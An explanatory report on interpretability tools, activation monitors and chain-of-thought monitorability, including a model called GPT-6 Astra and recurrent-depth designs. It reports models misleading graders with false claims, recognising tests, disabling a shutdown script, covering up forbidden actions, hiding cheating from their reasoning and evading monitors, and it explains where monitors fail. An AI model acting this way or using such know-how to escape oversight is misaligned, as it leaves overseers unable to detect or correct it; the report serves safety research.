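A list of features describes one point in the network, and circuit tracing tries to connect features at different points. Researchers replace part of each layer's computation with features, run the model on one prompt, and estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. A contribution is roughly the feature's strength times the weight of the connection, so a feature with strength 2 and a connection of 0.3 adds about 0.6 to the next feature. The researchers then discard the weak connections, and the rest form an attribution graph for that prompt.

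In one such case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The attribution graph suggested that it did so because it had already activated a feature for numbers ending in 91 while processing the question, and this feature outweighed the one for 92 that came from the tool.

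In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers judged that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and a coding agent's transcript can run to many thousands. The published examples are mostly from the successful quarter, so they make the method look more dependable than it was. The original method also didn't explain the model's attention, so a graph could show which earlier words an answer drew on but not why the model attended to them. The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now an old and small model.

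### Turning activations into text

Newer tools produce words instead of numbered features. The simplest is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging many of these tables gives one fixed conversion from a middle layer's activations to the words they make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

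Other tools write whole sentences. Projects such as *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. They make two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation list in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered numbers are close. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

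FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the two copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models, the largest of them Opus 4.6, leaving 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The FVE rises with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many steps.

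The descriptions have helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply and before any obvious cue in the question, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut it had been told to avoid and added a line claiming that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

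The descriptions can also be wrong. The verbaliser's output includes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. For instance, its description of a passage on Korean history included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes and put more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring words. This advice is sensible, but it comes from checking claims about the text, which anyone can do by reading it. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model was thinking, and nobody can check claims about that by reading the text.

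Changing a description and watching the model's behaviour is a better test. When Opus 4.6 began a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, a description of its activations suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. The description therefore captured something that affected the output, but not the whole plan.

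The method takes a lot of compute both to train and to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it may take too much compute and time at frontier scale because it trains two full language models in several stages. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. Once trained, the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation list, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe much longer transcripts this way.

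### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Most of this work assumes that neurons are hard to read because of superposition. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. In the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Architectural changes that other researchers had made to help deep layers learn raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. Smaller networks used broader concepts rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

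Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to have several functions have extended an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

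If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the losses of reconstruction. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a result that gives this some support, from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. With a scaling exponent of 0.060, that is equivalent to losing about 38% of the training compute, which is a large loss but far smaller than the 90% or more that Bushnaq estimated for an autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models.

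In the image model, readability was a by-product of changes that engineers wanted anyway, so it required no trade-off. It is too early to assume the same for frontier language models. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the findings apply to models with secret architectures. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it.

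Even if every neuron had a correct label, the labels would not explain an answer. In a network with a million neurons, the strongest 8% of activations still number 80,000 per token, and someone would have to find out which of them mattered and how they combined.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, partly because its own and other people's results had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tracking how accurate and how sparse the reconstructions were. It now thinks this taught it little, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. Disabling one part of a network can also understate what that part did, because other parts may take over its work. Nanda and colleagues suspect that a model's behaviour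 depends on some clear structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has made progress only on the clear structure.

The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests, apparently because it had learned to recognise them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference, a steering vector, to make it less aware that it was in a test. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not do better than this one pair of prompts. (The vector might have made the model misbehave in some other way, but Nanda and colleagues doubt it.)

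The team now chooses tasks with measurable results, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over allowing the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied.

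One commenter objected that this way of choosing research would have ruled out Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and think some of the field should continue it. They also want results within about ten years, and preferably sooner, because very powerful AI might arrive in two to five. The objection is fair for science in general, but a developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't rely on a future breakthrough.

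Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Demand for quick answers has also grown. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

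Neither team has abandoned interpretability, and Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. But a rule requiring developers to fully understand a model before release would demand something that two of the leading teams no longer expect to deliver soon. In 2025, Amodei set a more limited goal for interpretability, which was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That still looks like the right kind of target, but Lindsey's description of the current monitors suggests that Anthropic has not reached it.

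### What activation monitors can do

An activation monitor reads a model's activations while it works and raises an alarm when they match a worrying pattern. The simplest kind is a probe that computes one score,

s = w · h + c

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant c. For a list of 4,096 numbers this takes about 8,000 operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion to process the same token. A developer can therefore run a probe on everything the model does at almost no cost, and save the slower text-writing tools for cases that look suspicious.

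According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. An alarm from such a monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

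Even a fairly accurate monitor can flag mostly innocent transcripts when misconduct is rare. Suppose ten transcripts in a million contain serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag nine real cases and about a thousand innocent ones. Investigators can read a thousand transcripts, so the monitor is useful to them. But if a system stopped the model at every flag, more than 99% of the stops would be mistaken, and it would still miss one of the ten real cases.

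### Whether the methods keep pace

Model size alone doesn't seem to stop these tools from working. Sparse autoencoders continued to work on frontier models, and Cammarata's neurons were about as readable in the largest open models as in smaller ones. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions scored best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The researchers trained the three tools differently, so neither result establishes a trend. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, so the compute per description grows in proportion to the model's size.

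Longer tasks are harder to deal with, because researchers can examine only a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a test by checking 50 random tokens from each transcript. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had never voiced any suspicion. But in an evaluation where the model had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had stated openly. If the revealing passage makes up 1% of a transcript, 50 random tokens will miss it completely with a probability of

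0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

and an agent that works for hours may reveal its intentions in much less than 1% of what it writes. In this case the tokens right beside the open statement didn't show awareness either, so a larger sample might not have helped.

The choice of layer also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers. Agents with the text-writing tool found the root cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable advantage. But the team had applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. At a later layer, the tool's descriptions mentioned some of the habits but never their common cause. Researchers studying a new model would not know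 in advance which layer to use.

### Letting AI do the analysis

A large autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system that uses language models to write the labels and then scores them. Cammarata expects AI agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. If agents can do in minutes what took a researcher several hours, the main limit on how much of a model anyone can examine would be compute rather than labour, and developers can buy compute more easily than they can hire experienced researchers.

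Someone would also have to check the agents' explanations. In the investigation of Haiku 3.5, one Claude model investigated, a modified copy of Haiku 3.5 described the activations, and another Claude model graded the reports. Humans contributed to the grading only by marking 22 reports by hand and adjusting the instructions until the grader agreed with them. All these models could share a blind spot. The investigating agents were biased, since they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training. They did better with access only to the pretraining data, which contained the documents implicated in the problem, than with access to all the training data.

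Models that answer questions about activations can invent convincing reasons. One model, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, explained that users choose a certain code because it is memorable, which was irrelevant. Rewording a question changed such models' scores by up to 10%.

People can test an explanation that implies a particular change in behaviour, as the researchers did with the rabbit and the mouse, so they can check a random sample of explanations instead of repeating all of the agents' work. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all predicted the effect of a change correctly, probably fewer than about 1% of the agents' explanations would fail the same test. Current descriptions are far from that standard, since the mouse experiment worked about half the time. A random sample may also miss the rare, dangerous behaviour that the developer most wants to understand.

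## Whether models will keep reasoning in readable text

Activation tools give developers a partial and often uncertain view of a model's reasoning. The chain of thought is easier to use, because a reasoning model writes it mostly in ordinary language and anyone with access can read it. This text came with a training method that developers adopted for performance rather than safety, so for a time they could inspect a model's reasoning without giving anything up. In September 2026, however, OpenAI released a model that can do much more of its work without writing, and found in its own tests that the model is harder to monitor.

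### Why the text is informative

Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, illustrates reasoning with the puzzle of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A reasoning model might try 5 and 5, note that their product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. The model uses the text as a scratch pad, and a reader can follow both the failed attempt and the successful one.

The model needs the scratch pad because it has a fixed number of layers. While it processes a token, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for that token and the ones before it. If each layer carries out one step, a calculation with 100 steps, each depending on the one before, can't be completed in a single pass through 44 layers. The model can continue the calculation by writing an intermediate result as a token, which then enters at the first layer. Long reasoning in an ordinary transformer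 therefore has to pass through text, though that text need not be complete or clear.

Whether the model also reasons candidly in that text depends on training. Pachocki argues that if developers reward only the outcome and never grade the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad ideas in its chain of thought. OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise it. Pachocki doesn't claim that the text reveals everything, since a harmful tendency may never appear there if the model can act on it without reasoning.

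Readable reasoning added nothing to the compute for training, but monitoring it takes some compute because another model has to read the text. A monitor one-tenth the size of the model, reading every token once, would add roughly a tenth to the compute for running the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the compute for monitoring all of that model's work with tools as significant. Still, the text has been worth reading. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford points out in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026) that investigators depended on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

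### The 2025 warning

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI had already warned that models might not keep reasoning in readable text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which Pachocki co-authored, called monitoring that reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by one of the paper's lead authors, describes several ways the chain of thought could stop being monitorable. Long reinforcement learning may make the text drift away from legible English, since the reward depends on the answer, not the wording. Models already used some words in idiosyncratic ways. Developers might also train the model to make its reasoning look nice, or include a monitor's verdict in the reward, which teaches the model to satisfy the monitor. Even if they avoid both, training on other outputs may shape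 the chain of thought indirectly.

New architectures could also move reasoning out of readable text. The 2025 paper cited research on "latent reasoning", in which a model does more of its thinking in activations before it writes a token. A developer could create any of these risks without deciding against monitoring, just by trying to make a model faster, more capable or more pleasant to read.

### How to measure monitorability

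Researchers give a monitor a model's chain of thought, its actions or both, ask a question about what the model did, and compare the monitor's answer with the truth. A common score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two. If a coding agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 honest runs, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags a random share q of the runs scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

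The difficult part of testing a monitor is knowing what the model actually did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three ways to find out. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to the question, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to identify something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

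Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a simpler approach in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model grade the text for legibility, or whether a person can follow it, and for coverage, or whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Developers can apply this to any chain of thought without having to make the model misbehave. But a model that took its answer from a hint could write a clear and complete derivation afterwards and score well on both, while a monitor looking for the hint's influence would find nothing. Emmons and colleagues therefore present their scores as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

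### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's December 2025 study used 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains were easier to monitor. Two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, which rose in their early steps. One clear exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning aimed at pleasing the user and where scores were very low.

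The results for model size were less encouraging. The researchers pretrained a family of models over a hundredfold range of compute, then gave each the same reinforcement-learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding. A larger model performs more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place in activations, which could make it harder to monitor. The results broadly supported this concern. A developer could roughly match the capability of a large model that reasons briefly by running a smaller model that reasons for longer, and the smaller model would be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute this requires a "monitorability tax".

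An invented example shows how to calculate it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 400 billion parameters solves a task with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses

2 × 400 billion × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10^15 operations

If a model with 100 billion parameters solves it just as often but needs 12,000 tokens, it uses 2.4 × 10^15 operations, so the tax is 50%. The extra computation gives the monitor six times as much text to read. The user may also wait longer, because even if the small model writes three times as fast, it takes twice as long to finish.

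OpenAI also uses the term for a different comparison, in which both options use the same compute. If the developer has more compute than the large model needs at low effort, it can let that model reason for longer, or switch to the smaller model and let it reason for much longer still. Switching slightly reduces capability and greatly improves monitorability. Here the tax is the lost performance, and adding it to the extra compute from the first comparison would count the same sacrifice twice.

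Neither version affects training compute in the way that sparse weights do, and the smaller model takes less compute to train. But a large model that already reasons for as long as is useful may solve problems that no smaller model can solve, however long it reasons. A developer who wants more monitorability in that case has to accept a less capable system. The estimates are also rough, because OpenAI trained each model only once, one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend, and the capability tests resembled the training tasks.

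A less demanding option is to ask the model afterwards, with its original reasoning still in context, whether it used the hint or did something suspicious. Monitors performed better when they read the chain of thought from this follow-up, and better still when researchers repeated the question. Reading only the answers helped less, so the reasoning revealed more than the answers did. Developers would need to do this only for cases that needed closer review.

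### What happens when training penalises the text

A developer who finds a chain of thought that plans to cheat might want to penalise it. The trouble is that training can then reward silence as much as honesty. Write the reward as

R = S − λm

where S is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, m is 1 if the text mentions cheating and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty. Say an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a cheat always passes. With λ at 0.8, cheating openly earns 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 an honest attempt earns on average. Cheating without mentioning it earns 1. A larger λ makes open cheating even less attractive but leaves silent cheating at 1. The penalty can stop the behaviour only if the model is unable to cheat without writing about it.

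Google has described a case of this in a small training run, separate from any production model, where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the chain of thought. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

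As a rough calculation, suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and that number grew by 26%. Cheats it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone relying on the reasoning text would have seen cheating fall by about 10% when it had actually risen by 26%. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have been further off.

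In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, though one small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The penalty also didn't make the model cheat less, so the developer lost information about the cheating without reducing it.

Direct penalties are easy to forbid, at least in principle, but indirect pressure is harder to avoid. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so a habit learned in one may carry over to the other. In its 2025 study, OpenAI also warned that limits on length encourage models to reason less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. Developers may not notice the result for some time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over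 its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### Training for clearer reasoning

The opposite approach is to reward informative text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models after pretraining to be easier to monitor. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. A model could inflate this result by copying material into its reasoning, but recall was still 35.6% after the researchers removed copied text.

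This is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of cases. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the monitorability score rose from 3.48 to 3.65 out of 4. On Scruples, the share of cases in which the text contained the relevant reasoning rose from 15% to 19%, well within the margin of error. Monitorability barely improved for the kind of reasoning that was already hardest to detect.

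Rewarding monitorability also puts pressure on the text. A model might learn to write what convinces the monitor instead of what guided its decision. Researchers would need to train with one kind of monitor and test with others, and check that changing the written reasoning changes the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* includes a check of the second kind to make sure a high score reflects more than the wording.

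### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was quite different. Using the same evaluation suite as in 2025, the company found a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Astra was also much more robust to attack, so one requirement improved while another declined.)

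Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap was especially large at medium effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap closed in several environments, particularly for long chains. Having the model write more might therefore recover some of the loss, but it would bring back a version of the monitorability tax.

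In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The first tested whether a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. In the second, a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more often said outright that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. More text of this kind would not help a monitor much.

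A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. When it had access to everything, including the chain of thought, it generally did worse with Astra, because Astra's chain of thought was less useful to it. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

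Astra can also follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can control how it writes its reasoning could also tailor it to a monitor that reads it. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

AISI tested how well the models could solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which may have inflated its estimate.

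A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, supports the direction of the change but leaves its size uncertain. The researchers used 37 benchmarks covering mathematics, puzzles, language and coding. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the set had too few long tasks to show the limit of its ability. With 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. It fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. Dropping the nearly perfect scores gave 9.2 minutes. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their earlier median forecast was that the horizon would not reach about half an hour until the end of the decade.

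The raw scores are firmer evidence. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1%. Some tasks remained difficult, including sudoku, where accuracy rose only from 25% to 31%. Appending meaningless counting numbers to the mathematics problems also raised Astra's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Those tokens gave the model room for more computation but contained no reasoning for a monitor to read.

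When Astra does write out its reasoning, it uses a compressed style. AISI could generally understand the text but found more unclear phrases than in earlier models' reasoning, though some of these would probably make sense in context. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible later in long tasks. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors or measure how well it can be monitored overall.

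OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned than Sol and more likely to respect security restrictions. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that part of the evidence for this comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, which has become a less reliable source. The objection applies to OpenAI's attempts to find out whether Astra behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, but not to tests that measure what the model did.

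### Recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, and some safety researchers feared that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning. Raschka explains the technique using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a different model whose design is public. It passes each token's activations through its 22 layers, then sends the result through the same layers again before predicting the next token. Each token therefore goes through 44 layer applications, although the model stores weights for only 22 layers.

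Such a model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language, but that isn't true of these designs in general, since the model produces a token after each set of passes. What changes is how much it can work out between tokens. Two passes through 22 layers allow about as many dependent steps as one pass through 44. A research model from 2025 shows how much further the method could go. It has two initial layers, a block of four that it repeats r times, and two final layers, which makes

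4 + 4r

layer applications per token. With 8 repetitions that is 36, and with 64 it is 260. Whoever runs the model can choose the number, without retraining it. Performance on an everyday-inference test levelled off after about eight repetitions, while mathematics and coding continued to benefit from more.

Reusing layers, as Nanbeige does, reduces the storage needed for weights. A model that uses every layer r times needs only 1/r as many layer weights as an ordinary model of the same depth, a saving of 50% for two passes and 90% for ten. Kahn reports that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but Raschka's account does not support a saving of that size for running a model like Nanbeige. The second pass takes about as much computation as 22 more ordinary layers. The model must also keep separate records of earlier tokens for each pass, so it saves no memory on those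 records. The reported figure may come from confusing weights with computation, although some designs do save computation by sending easier tokens through fewer passes.

The fairest comparison gives both kinds of model the same compute per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. In a September 2026 paper that Raschka describes, researchers made this comparison with models of up to 54 billion parameters, where the looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. They estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. A developer who ruled out looping would therefore face an overhead factor of about 1.07 to 1.22, equivalent to 16 to 45 days of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. This overhead is meaningful but far smaller than the headline figure suggests. Nanbeige's developers also found that a third pass was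 not worth the extra computation.

Astra appears to use little recurrence, if any. Pachocki wrote that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI had not confirmed the design when Raschka wrote in September, and Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, but Raschka thinks recurrence is highly likely. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. For monitoring, the number of dependent steps between tokens matters more than whether the layers share weights.

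### Why monitorability fell

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

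OpenAI's researchers consider general capability the most likely explanation for models' increased control over their chain of thought. They found that, across several generations of models, this control rises together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. They are "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the increase, and "fairly confident" that the reasoning was not directly graded to any significant extent. Raschka likewise considers shorter reasoning a normal effect of better models, which make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and few people had worried that Sol's lower token use made its reasoning unreadable.

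*Astra is hard to monitor* says that capability explains much of the decline, but probably not all of it. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, but Astra's was 30 minutes. Monitorability also fell mainly in tests where the model might have a reason to conceal something. And Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had reduced models' control in OpenAI's earlier work.

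The last of these points is the strongest evidence, because it concerns a change during one model's training rather than a comparison with an expected trend. Something in Astra's reinforcement learning strengthened this ability, perhaps indirect pressure of the kind Pachocki describes or practice at harder tasks. The concentration in particular tests is weaker evidence, since those tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require.

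OpenAI's correlation also does not show whether recurrence or better pretraining caused the decline, because recurrence makes a model deeper, and a deeper model should be able to do more without writing. Small experiments are inconclusive. In one, a one-billion-parameter model that fed its final activations into the next step wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, but the difference disappeared after instruction tuning. The researchers did not test whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

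OpenAI could separate the causes by training two otherwise matched models, one with recurrence and one without, on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning, then comparing their monitorability at equal capability. A second pair could share an architecture and differ only in whether their messages to people and tools were graded during training. Without such experiments, greater capability within a single pass looks like the largest cause, and it is plausible that indirect training pressure added to it. A limited increase in depth may also have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

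The cause of the decline affects what it would take to reverse it. If a training practice is responsible, developers can change the practice. If recurrence is responsible, they can give it up and use modestly more compute. But if models need to write less only because they are more capable, the monitorability tax will grow with every generation. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore expresses the hope that OpenAI is wrong about the cause.

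### Limits on unreadable reasoning

Several people want laboratories to agree on limits before competition leaves them no choice. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications, because others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, would like frontier developers to commit to never training a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also wants laboratories to agree to rule out the most dangerous forms of training.

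One possible standard is a cap on the number of dependent layer applications between tokens. An auditor with access to the code could check it easily, and the compute penalty would probably be small currently. The cap would prevent a gradual move from two passes to two hundred. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries more about that move than about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth. However, a cap alone would not have prevented the decline in monitorability that OpenAI measured in Astra, because Astra's depth stayed within twice that of GPT-4.

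Another option is to require a minimum level of measured monitorability. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argues for shared bounds of this kind. They would apply whatever caused monitorability to decline, and developers could choose the least costly remedy. But the bounds would depend on tests that a model might recognise, and a developer under pressure to pass could train the chain of thought to satisfy the monitor. A standard would have to forbid that kind of training and keep some tests secret. It could also cost far more than a cap on depth, since a developer might have to withhold its most capable model if that model fell below the minimum.

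OpenAI has made a version of this commitment for itself. It says it will tolerate further loss of monitorability only up to a certain point, unless it finds other evidence that alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI does not specify that point in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wants legislation that would let independent experts examine such design decisions and report on them, instead of leaving people to argue over leaks on social media.

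Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposes making legible chains of thought a principle. He expects the technique to fail eventually and considers it a poor basis for coordination. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" suggested that developers preserve monitorability by whatever means, and predicted that within a year monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, doubted that prediction, except in the sense that chains of thought might lose almost all their value by then.

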